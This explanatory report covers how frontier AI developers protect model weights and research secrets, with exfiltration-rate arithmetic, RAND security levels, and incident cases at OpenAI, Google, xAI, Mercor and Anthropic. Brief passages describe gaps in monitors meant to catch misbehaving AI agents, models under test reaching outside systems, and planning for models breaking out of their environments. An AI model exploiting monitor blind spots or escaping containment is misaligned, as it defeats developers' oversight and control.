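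Monitoring can't catch theft in activity it doesn't cover. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of an Anthropic document, the company's automated monitors reviewed 25% of the more consequential actions that agents took through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. They also didn't cover every employee on clusters with very sensitive resources. The monitors are mainly meant to detect misbehaving AI, but a thief who had taken over an agent could escape detection through the same gaps. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended the monitors to most other uses of agents inside the company.

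### How long it takes to copy five terabytes

A developer can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave its network. The time a theft takes is:

time = file size ÷ outgoing rate

Copying out a 5-terabyte file takes about 58 days at 1 megabyte a second, or about 14 hours at 100 megabytes a second.

The extra time is useful only if the developer notices the theft before it ends. If its monitors had a 5% chance of noticing each day, they would have a 95% chance of catching a 58-day theft but only a 3% chance of catching a 14-hour one. RAND says that most intrusions by states and other persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so a developer with poor monitoring could lose the whole file even at the slower rate.

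A thief can also cut the 58 days to about two weeks by storing each weight with a quarter as many bits, though the model loses some quality. The limit has to apply to the secure area's total outgoing traffic, because if each machine could send 1 megabyte a second, a thief who controlled 50 of them would finish in little more than a day.

The limit on outgoing data must be high enough to let customers' answers through, but text takes up little room. A service writing to 30,000 users at once, at 50 tokens a second each and four bytes a token, would send 6 megabytes a second. A thief who disguised the weights as answers and used 1% of that traffic would need about two years and eight months to copy five terabytes.

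Other traffic is much heavier, because developers move training data, backups and sometimes the weights between data centres. Each transfer needs an exception to the output limits, and a thief might use that exception. This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about the limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not hinder anyone, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

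Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth in 2025, and in 2026 it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. RAND wants bandwidth limits built into hardware from level 4 up, because a hacker who takes over a server could switch off one set in software.

Someone could still carry the weights out of the building, since five terabytes fit on a portable drive. Level 3 therefore includes regular searches for unauthorised devices, and level 4 bans devices near the machines that store the weights.

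### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Limiting outgoing bandwidth does little to protect a short research secret. A secret of 150 characters takes up 150 bytes, which would leave the network in 0.15 milliseconds at 1 megabyte a second. Even at one byte a second, a limit that would make the developer's own work impossible, it would take only two and a half minutes. An employee could also memorize the secret and tell someone outside the company.

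RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it, including those who design improvements and those who make the model run faster. This is one reason RAND studied only weights. A developer could reach level 5 for its weights and still lose its training methods.

A developer can limit how much any one person knows. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had divided up its projects in this way. Staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared part of the office. OpenAI has since partitioned its offices as well.

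Suppose a developer has 400 researchers and 20 important secrets. If everyone knows everything, a rival that recruits one researcher gets all 20. If each researcher knows two, the rival gets two, and it needs at least ten recruits to collect the full set. Each secret is also safer, because 40 people know it instead of 400.

Compartments make research harder. Two people who each have half of an idea may never meet, and a team may spend weeks on an experiment that another team has already seen fail. Some managers have to know nearly everything, which makes them the obvious people to recruit. AI agents create a newer problem, because an agent that can search every document in the company can reveal all 20 secrets to anyone who can question it, unless the developer gives agents the same limits as people.

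Compartmentalizing research also can't keep a secret forever, because researchers change jobs. But a delay can be enough, because if a method leaks a year late, a better one may already have replaced it.

### Where the companies stand

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerable to state hackers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) adds that the reviews identified a risk of catastrophic misuse. Faisal reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, though Mehta describes both as below it.

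Anthropic objected that the reviewers had no access to its systems. This is a fair complaint, since outsiders can easily overestimate or underestimate defences they haven't seen. But the company's own description of its security is fairly close to the reviewers' verdict.

Anthropic protects its models to its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is different from RAND's SL3. It comprises more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at skilled attackers who do not work for a state. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how these controls protect its weights. According to the security blogger's summary, they cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several undiscovered software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand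 such attackers.

RAND's level 3 covers at least disgruntled employees and other insiders of similar ability. So a company that meets ASL-3 but has gaps against skilled insiders could reasonably be rated "just below" level 3. This makes the reviewers' rating more plausible, though it doesn't prove they were right.

Anthropic's appendix lists ten controls, including two-party approval, hardware security keys and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Six of them have caveats, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not identify which controls they apply to. Withholding information that would help an attacker is sensible, but it leaves the public unable to judge how strong the controls are.

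Anthropic also expects the task to get harder, because it is adding computing power from many providers, some less secure than others, and because AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defences. Another reason, according to the report, is that stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder. Anthropic, which has gone furthest in restricting its models, therefore agrees with critics who say that restricting access encourages theft.

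Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the present standard is not good enough and says it would be extremely bad if someone stole an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic seems to agree that the industry needs stronger security. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's safety policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it wants every developer to do. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet RAND's level 4 and protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, a standard that Anthropic itself does not yet meet.

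OpenAI and Google have published less that can be compared with RAND's levels. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used fingerprint checks, kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them. Several of these measures belong to level 3 or higher, but a developer has to apply them everywhere to reach that level. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended level-4 security for a model able to automate the work of the company's researchers, but it did not say how close Google was to that goal.

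Written commitments to secure model weights are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 of the policies it compared dealt with the security of weights, while nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But a developer can promise security "appropriate to the risk" without naming the attackers it expects to stop. RAND wrote its security levels partly to make such promises comparable.

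Both leading companies are also hiring people who know how spies work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of the security company Strider as saying that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Anthropic employs staff to look for internal risks. RAND considers experience of state attackers essential from level 4 upwards, since a security team that has only dealt with criminals won't know what to look for. A lack of this experience is one of the quicker gaps to close, because a company can hire an experienced investigator in months but may need years to rebuild a data centre.

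### What level 5 would take

RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. RAND listed only measures that needed no new scientific research, but engineers still had to develop several of them, and some could take years to put in place. The hardest part is letting customers use a model over the internet while its weights stay on an isolated network. RAND suggests running the model inside a sealed device, like those banks use to guard encryption keys, that would release only the model's answers.

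The Security Level 5 Task Force, a group of specialists in AI and security, is working on how developers could reach this level. Its premise is that work has to start before the need is obvious. A developer that waits until a state makes its model a top target will be unprotected while it waits for new hardware and a new building.

Controlled access could make level 5 easier to reach. A model that nobody outside the company uses does not need an internet connection, so its developer can isolate it much more thoroughly than one on sale. RAND's isolation rule already makes an exception for production models. Withholding a model may give a state more reason to steal it, but it may also give the developer a better chance of stopping the theft.

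Withholding a model from sale helps isolate it only if the developer gives up some convenience. If the agents that use a withheld model for research can also reach the internet, the model is hardly more isolated than one that is sold. A developer would have to move much of its research, and the people who do it, behind the same barrier as the model.

The cost of level-5 protection depends mainly on how much of a developer's computing has to meet that standard. If it added 10% (an invented figure) to the cost of Anthropic's $417 billion in leases, securing everything would cost about $42 billion. Securing a tenth of it, enough for the most sensitive models and research, would cost about $4 billion. A developer can save far more by limiting level-5 protection to the models whose theft would do the most harm than by looking for cheaper security measures.

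### The cost to research speed

The best public example of what a developer gives up for tighter security is the company-wide drive that Anthropic began in early April 2026, when its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

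The wages were a small part of the cost. Even at a generous guess of $1 million a year each, 150 engineers cost less than $40 million for three months. The value of what they would otherwise have built is harder to estimate. The drive may have delayed some new models, but Anthropic still released Fable 5 in June.

Even after all this, Anthropic did not claim in August to be safe from the most capable states. Levels 4 and 5 would presumably impose a larger and more lasting burden. Engineers can return to their old jobs after a three-month project, but a rule that researchers must work in a guarded room without their phones slows them down every day. Of the measures at these levels, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that harmed productivity, collaboration and company culture.

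A developer permanently slowed by 10% loses 1.2 months of progress a year. In the earlier example of a rival eight months behind, cutting the probability of theft from 50% to 10% added 2.8 months to the expected lead. If the rival could attempt theft only once, a 10% slowdown would cancel that gain in 28 months. A real rival can try again with each new model, so security remains worth the slowdown, but the calculation shows why a developer should care about small daily delays as much as large one-off projects.

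AI may reduce some of these costs. Anthropic has used its own models since Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests models. A developer with an unreleased model can fix its own network before attackers have a comparable model, which is the argument for Project Glasswing applied to the developer's own security. However, Anthropic now has to plan for its own models breaking out of its systems, as well as for outsiders using AI to break in.

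### Who should pay

A developer loses revenue when a rival steals its model, so it has commercial reasons to pay for protection against criminals and industrial spies. But if a foreign military used the stolen model, most of the harm would fall on others. So a company left to itself will probably spend less on defending against states than its country would want. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security may lose customers to one that doesn't.

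A rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage. In an older proposal, Anthropic suggested starting with government contracts. Agencies would buy only from AI companies and cloud providers that followed certain security practices, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive changes. Since most frontier developers rent computers from a few American cloud companies, this condition would reach nearly the whole industry, and sooner than a new law could. It would have less effect on a developer that owns its data centres and does not need the government as a customer.

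Reaching level 5 takes more than rules. RAND expects developers to need help from the national security community, which employs some of the best state hackers and so knows how they work. It can warn a company about a specific operation and test its defences with methods that no private firm has. It can also investigate job applicants more thoroughly than an employer can.

This kind of help costs taxpayers much less than building secure data centres, and the case for spending public money on those data centres is much weaker. Anthropic's money on hand would cover the hypothetical $4 billion for its most sensitive systems more than 30 times over. A subsidy would make more sense for shared technology, such as RAND's sealed device for running models, because every developer could use it and none has much reason to pay for its rivals' share.

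Government help also has a drawback for a developer, because officials who guard its network will learn a great deal about its models. After the June export-control order, a developer might reasonably want a written agreement before it lets officials in, specifying what they may see and do. Its customers abroad may also want to read that agreement.

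## Security incidents at AI developers and their suppliers

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a frontier model's weights from a leading developer. Developers and their suppliers have lost research know-how, chip designs, source code and training data, though two of the best-known cases are still allegations. No public evidence shows that a rival caught up with a leader as a result, but outsiders would often have no way of knowing.

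### OpenAI's internal messages

As Toner told the Senate, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had told its staff in April 2023 but had not told the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

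Researchers' messages can reveal which ideas worked and which experiments failed. A rival that read them could have avoided repeating some failed experiments, and nobody could have detected this from its next model. The public doesn't know exactly what the hacker read or whether anyone else saw it. By the time the break-in became public, the information was at least 15 months old, so much of it had probably gone out of date or reached competitors in other ways.

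### Google's chip files

Google employee Linwei Ding moved confidential files from the company's network to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. In March 2024, prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging him with four counts of trade-secret theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding had been secretly working for two technology companies based in China. A jury found him guilty in January 2026. Toner says this was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, a U.S. law against stealing trade secrets.

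Much of the material concerned Google's TPUs, the chips it designs for AI. These files are less useful to a Chinese company than model weights, because the company would still need a factory able to make the chips. Some of the ideas might help in designing a simpler chip, but no rival is publicly known to have built one from them.

The trial couldn't settle that question either, because prosecutors had to prove that Ding took the files and what he meant to do with them, not that a competitor had successfully used them. The legal process was also slow compared with AI research. The conviction came more than two years after the last theft, and a company that had received the files in 2023 would have had that long to use them.

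### xAI's source code

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025. Li had been one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to every part of the company's technology, according to the complaint as reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site. xAI alleged that Li had uploaded confidential data to personal storage on July 25, three days before resigning to take a job at OpenAI. Li denies wrongdoing.

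Within a week, a judge issued an emergency order that did not decide the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over personal devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, Li could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. The court probably could not have moved faster, but the alleged upload was already more than five weeks old, and deleting files would not remove any information Li remembered.

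In September xAI sued OpenAI as well, and that case failed. Judge Rita Lin dismissed a first version in February 2026. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quotes Lin as writing that Li and another employee had transferred source code to personal devices, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told or encouraged them to. (At this stage a judge generally takes the plaintiff's factual claims as given, so Lin was not finding that the transfers happened.)

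xAI then focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin ruled on June 15 that asking candidates about past work is routine, and dismissed the suit permanently, as reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

The ruling means that xAI failed to make a case against OpenAI, not that an investigation cleared it. xAI's lawyers had argued that they could not get evidence of encouragement until the court let them demand OpenAI's records, but Lin held that they needed more than suspicion to do so. This requirement protects companies from competitors who would sue on suspicion alone to search their records, but it also means that a lawsuit may never establish whether a rival benefited.

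Even a company that gets to see its rival's records may struggle to prove that the rival used a stolen secret, a problem discussed in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. A copied program may contain recognisable lines of code, but someone looking at a model's weights usually can't tell which training recipe produced them.

The FBI has also been investigating Li. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, pointed out that anything Li says in the civil case could help the criminal case, while staying silent could hurt him in the civil one. Li, who knows the most about what happened, therefore has a strong reason not to explain it.

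### Anthropic's mistakes in spring 2026

In March 2026, information about Claude Mythos Preview became public earlier than planned because Anthropic had misconfigured the system that manages its website's content. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. In April, outsiders began using Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls these incidents "blunders" and presents them as evidence of low basic security.

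The first mistake can't have helped a rival much. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, so a competitor learned what was possible at most about five weeks early.

The source code was probably more useful to competitors. A programming assistant needs software that controls the model's input, lets it run commands and checks the results, and a competitor could study how Anthropic had built this. But such software doesn't make a weak model strong, and no rival has been shown to have used the code to close a gap.

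These two mistakes are also only indirect evidence about the security of Anthropic's weights, because a company can publish a web page too early and still guard its most sensitive servers well. But the mistakes show that people can bypass expensive defences by accident, which is a good reason to make dangerous actions impossible instead of relying on everyone to be careful.

In July, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems.

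### Four terabytes from Mercor

Mercor supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner told the Senate on April 22, 2026, that hackers had breached Mercor two weeks earlier and taken four terabytes of data, much of which could probably help train advanced models.

Four terabytes is roughly the size of a frontier model's weights, but it is hard to say how much of the data would be useful for training. If a tenth of it was usable text, which is only a guess, that text would come to 100 billion tokens at four bytes each, about 16 times the size that the Center for a New American Security gives for DeepSeek R1's fine-tuning set. The useful part could be far smaller if most of the data was video or business records.

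A Chinese developer short of expert-written examples could use such data in place of some distillation, and restricting Claude's or ChatGPT's customers would not prevent this. A leading developer's own security wouldn't prevent it either, because the files were on someone else's computers.

Nobody has publicly identified a model trained on the stolen data. The breach's only reported effect on a restricted model was that it helped the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview.

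### A recorder behind the television

OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room in its San Francisco offices on September 30, 2026. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI used its own models to trace the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company and a Saudi national, and concluded that he had planted it a few days earlier. It told the FBI and fired him.

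Agents arrested Alfozan on October 9, and the case became public four days later. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Prosecutors say security footage showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no permission to use it. After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera, which filmed him entering the room and looking behind the television. He had also used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

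Prosecutors made their most serious claims later, in a November 25 court filing. They said they had found dozens of recordings of meetings, many of which may contain trade secrets. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that prosecutors also found AI-generated transcripts, which they say Alfozan had sorted by date and content. If this is right, the recording may have started well before OpenAI found the device.

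It is much less clear whether anyone else heard the recordings. Prosecutors say that Alfozan discussed Saudi AI projects with a member of the royal family. They also say that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the United States in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Such close ties, if real, could give someone a motive, but the allegations don't show that he handed anything over.

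Alfozan's lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On November 24 a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that prosecutors replied that the investigation was not finished, and that they were due to ask a court on December 3 to put him back in custody.

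The charge is illegal interception of conversations, so a conviction would not require proof that any secret reached a competitor. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

Limits on outgoing data don't protect what people say in meetings, because a recorder that stores sound and that someone carries out in a pocket never touches the company's network. The useful defences are cameras, device searches and rules about who can enter a room. OpenAI apparently had no camera in the conference room when someone put the recorder there.

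### Job applicants with false identities

In a filing before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more such attempts. In the same filing, quoted by Constantin, it also warned that states and competitors could pressure people after they join.

Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure on staff may be hypothetical. The warning about false applicants is stronger evidence, because Anthropic wrote that this had already happened. It did not say how many there were, who sent them or whether it hired any, and some may have wanted only a salary.

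Developers are starting to plan for the possibility that they will hire a spy. Constantin reports that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such barriers limit what a spy hired elsewhere in the company can learn, but they do little if the lab itself hires one.

### What the thieves and accidents exposed

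The table sorts the cases by route and by what the developer or supplier lost.

| Route | Frontier weights | Code | Know-how | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | – | xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Google chip files, 2022–23; OpenAI meetings, 2026 (alleged) | – |
| Supplier | – | – | – | Mercor, 2026 |
| Intrusion | – | – | OpenAI messages, 2023 | – |
| Accident | – | Claude Code, 2026 | Early details of Mythos Preview, 2026 | – |

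The weights column has no entries. The closest cases are the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, but neither was the best model of its time. The table omits the outsiders who used Mythos Preview because they apparently took no files.

### Why hearing nothing is weak evidence

A theft becomes public only if someone notices it and then tells people. If the victim has a chance d of detecting each theft and a chance r of disclosing one it has detected, then the chance that none of n thefts becomes public is:

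(1 − d × r)ⁿ

A lack of reported thefts of weights is weak evidence that none have occurred. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that there have been three thefts, the victims had a 30% chance of noticing each one, and they would disclose half of those they noticed. The chance of hearing about none of them is then (1 − 0.3 × 0.5)³, or 61%. Someone who had thought three thefts and no thefts equally likely should, after hearing of none, lower the probability of three thefts from 50% to 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 1), or 38%.

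Better monitoring and disclosure would make a lack of reported thefts much more informative. If the chance of detecting a theft and the chance of disclosing a detected one were both 90%, three thefts would all stay hidden only 0.7% of the time, and the same person could be almost sure that they had not happened.

Some people have looked for evidence of theft in rivals' models. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at leading developers in an investigation coordinated with the State Department. The Washington Times (2024) reported that one insider described a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the developer's own work. Gladstone's founders found this baffling, because a spy agency has no reason to enter a stolen model in a public ranking.

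They were right that the official's reasoning was poor, but the absence of a matching model is some evidence against frequent theft for the benefit of Chinese companies. If those companies were regularly receiving the latest American weights, their public models should not be four to ten months behind. The absence is almost no evidence against a theft by an agency that keeps the model for its own hackers.

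Edouard Harris, one of the founders, claimed more than the article supports when he said that American work was "just being stolen on a routine basis". The article describes lax habits, such as staff working on laptops in coffee shops, but no theft. Poor security makes an undetected theft more plausible, but it doesn't show that one occurred.

### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a rival copying a model to catch up would not meet that condition. The law also requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but that requirement does not oblige them to disclose a theft.

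New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows the California law but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. A shorter deadline is useful when a stolen model could hurt people soon, but it doesn't help the public learn about thefts that fall outside the law's definition of an incident.

Neither law seems written for the kinds of loss in the table. OpenAI had messages stolen and xAI lost source code, but neither loss involved model weights, and Mercor is a supplier rather than a frontier developer. Even a reportable incident might not become public quickly, because California keeps individual reports confidential and publishes anonymised summaries.

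Stock-market rules may lead AI developers to disclose more security incidents. Anthropic is now a listed company, and American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about problems that are important to the business. But a company that has lost a research secret may see no immediate effect on its sales, and can argue in good faith that investors don't need to know.

A law could instead require developers to tell the government confidentially about any theft of frontier weights, even if it had harmed no one. Officials could then warn other developers without making the weakness public. This would raise the chance of disclosure, r in the formula, but developers would still have to notice the theft first.

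### Why the known cases involve people and suppliers

Most of the known cases involve employees or suppliers, partly because they are easier routes in. An employee already has a password and knows which files are valuable. A supplier may hold sensitive data from several developers but have a smaller security budget than any of them.

Employees and criminals who steal from AI developers or their suppliers are also easier to catch and identify than states. When an employee takes files, the company has a suspect, and a lawsuit or prosecution puts the details into public records. The cases at Google and xAI, and the recorder at OpenAI, became widely known this way. Criminals who rob a supplier may announce it themselves to demand payment or find buyers. A state that breaks into a developer's network has good reason to stay quiet, and the developer may never find out which country was responsible.

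The known cases could therefore give the wrong idea of which route is most common. Suppose half of all insider thefts become public but only a tenth of network intrusions do. Three known insider thefts would suggest about six in total (3 ÷ 0.5), while one known intrusion would suggest ten (1 ÷ 0.1). With so few cases, either estimate could be badly wrong, but a developer would be making a mistake if it spent its whole security budget on watching employees because insider thefts appear most often in the news.

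## What theft did for the rivals of other technology firms

Nobody has shown that an AI developer caught up with a rival by stealing from it, so the best evidence of what theft can do comes from other industries. In those industries, thieves gained most when they already had nearly everything else they needed. The Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel could use stolen control software immediately because it already built turbines. In 2016, the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT allegedly obtained Samsung's recipe for manufacturing a chip, but it took about seven more years to mass-produce that chip.

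### Software for turbines that Sinovel already built

American Superconductor (AMSC) developed software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. In early 2011, Sinovel had contracts to buy more than $800 million in AMSC products and services. Sinovel persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, an engineering manager at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join it and bring the technology with him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, Karabasevic secretly downloaded source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin on March 7. Sinovel then copied software made from that code into turbines in Massachusetts.

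Sinovel needed little besides AMSC's stolen code, because it had the turbines and engineers who knew AMSC's products, and a copy of a program works as well as the original. IndustryWeek's *China Wind Turbine Maker Guilty of Stealing US Trade Secrets* reported that the code let Sinovel drop its orders with AMSC. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, AMSC then lost over $1 billion in shareholder equity and nearly 700 jobs, more than half its staff.

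AMSC lost its lead on the version of the code that Karabasevic took. The trial evidence doesn't show whether Sinovel could have written the next version itself, though hiring someone who understood the code would have helped.

AMSC sold Sinovel products that relied on its code but kept the code itself, much as an AI developer sells a model's answers but keeps the weights. One employee with a password was enough to defeat this form of controlled access.

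A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, nearly seven years after the theft. The judge imposed a $1.5 million fine, which the U.S. Department of Justice described as the maximum. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million (DelGatto, 2018, *Sinovel Fined for AMSC Trade Secret Theft*), about 7% of the value of the contracts.

### Samsung's recipe for memory chips

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. A DRAM recipe lists about 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment, temperatures and pressures for each. In 2016 Samsung became the first company to develop an 18-nanometre DRAM process, which took five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion).

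CXMT was founded that June. South Korean prosecutors say it soon had a written plan, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* describes. CXMT would get Samsung's recipe by September, hire key Samsung engineers by October, and finish development in July 2017. By August 2018 it would be making 10,000 wafers a month. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips.)

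Investigators found that a Samsung engineer named Park copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016, according to a Korean news report, *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026). The Chinese chipmaker CXMT's own first recipe had been poor. After Park joined, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards. Limits on Samsung's outgoing network traffic could not have stopped Park from taking the information in a notebook.

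CXMT also needed much more than what was in the notebook. A local government in China invested 2.6 trillion won (about $1.8 billion). CXMT offered Samsung's engineers at least twice their salaries, and prosecutors say that three of them received $1 million to $2 million each over four to six years. In 2018 CXMT spent about $1 billion on equipment in a single order. Prosecutors also say that it got more technology from another Korean chipmaker, SK Hynix, through a supplier (Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*). They say that a former Samsung employee "corrected and verified" the leaked steps (Wccftech's *Former Samsung Executives And Employees Charged For Leaking Billion-Dollar 10nm DRAM Tech*), so even an accurate copy of the steps probably needed more work.

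With all this help, CXMT began mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, five years later than planned and seven years after Samsung had developed it. CXMT took longer to turn the recipe into a product than Samsung had taken to develop the process, though Samsung had started with decades of experience. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology to skip years* (2026) reported testimony from Jeon, a former Samsung manager and one of CXMT's first Korean employees, that the company began without basic laboratories and never planned to do its own research. Without the recipe, a company like that might have needed far more than seven years, or might never have succeeded, and nobody has a good estimate of how many years the recipe saved.

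Jeon is an important witness but not an ideal one. Jeon denied the charges throughout the first trial, was sentenced to seven years in prison, and then confessed on appeal. In October the appeal court reduced the sentence to five years (*'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026)). Jeon had estimated equipment costs and claimed to know nothing about the 18-nanometre process itself, but was "100%" certain that the recipe was Samsung's. Jeon reasoned that no company would order a whole production line at once without a recipe it knew would work. That inference is reasonable, but a company with government money and a tight schedule might have taken the risk.

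Most of the other defendants say they did not know that anyone had stolen the recipe. They say Samsung's former engineers rebuilt it by pooling their experience and memories. ZDNet Korea reported that Jeon told the first court that engineers could rebuild the recipe from memory, then told the appeal court that they could not. Prosecutors pointed out that the recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after CXMT hired a specialist in one type of equipment, but the specialist could have brought either documents or experience.

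The physical evidence is stronger. In 2022, investigators found photographs of Samsung's recipe while searching a server in a different case. About six years had passed since Park filled the notebook, and Samsung could no longer keep the recipe from CXMT.

Samsung also lost sales. According to 채, prosecutors estimate that the leak cost it about 5 trillion won in revenue in 2024 alone, roughly three times what the process had cost to develop. CXMT's share of the world DRAM market is 10% according to Tom's Hardware and about 5% according to *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”* (유, 2026). Many buyers don't need the newest memory chips, so CXMT could take customers from Samsung while still years behind. An AI developer could lose customers in the same way to a rival with a cheap copy of last year's model.

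### More than 300 successful thefts

*America's Endangered AI* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Harvard researcher Fred Heiding and former US national cyber director Chris Inglis, cites a much larger set of cases. Researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, catalogued more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. Heiding and Inglis write that the United States failed to secure its technology in every one. The essay doesn't explain how the researchers found the incidents or decided which were severe.

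That makes about ten successful thefts a year, which is good evidence that Chinese spies are persistent and often get what they want. It doesn't show what share of their attempts succeed, because the catalogue leaves out the failures. 300 successes would be a success rate of 75% if there were 400 attempts, but only 1% if there were 30,000. A company deciding whether better security is worth the expense would need to know which rate is closer to the truth. The catalogue also leaves out thefts that nobody has noticed, so the true number of successes is probably higher.

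Such a list might omit attempts like an alleged Russian operation against the software company Palantir. In November 2026, American prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a Russian national, with stalking and acting as an agent of Moscow (Martin, 2026, *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*). The indictment does not name Palantir, but describes a large defence and technology company whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. D'iu allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés near the office, and carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from nearby employees. His handlers paid him $45,000.

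The court filings don't show whether the operation obtained any data. Constantin reports that the Financial Times cited the operation as a sign that hostile states now target the largest technology companies. But D'iu told investigators that the company was a target because it was helping Ukraine, so the case provides little evidence about whether theft helps a follower catch up.

A successful theft may not help the thief's industry. Heiding and Inglis give the example of Nortel, once Canada's largest technology company. Chinese hackers took its patents and know-how in 2004, it declared bankruptcy in 2009, and the Chinese company Huawei took its place in the market. But Nortel had also been through an accounting scandal and the collapse of the dot-com boom, and the order of events doesn't show that Huawei used the stolen files. To measure what theft did for rivals, the researchers would have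 to record how many of the 300 incidents led to a competing product, and how soon.

### Know-how that a thief cannot copy

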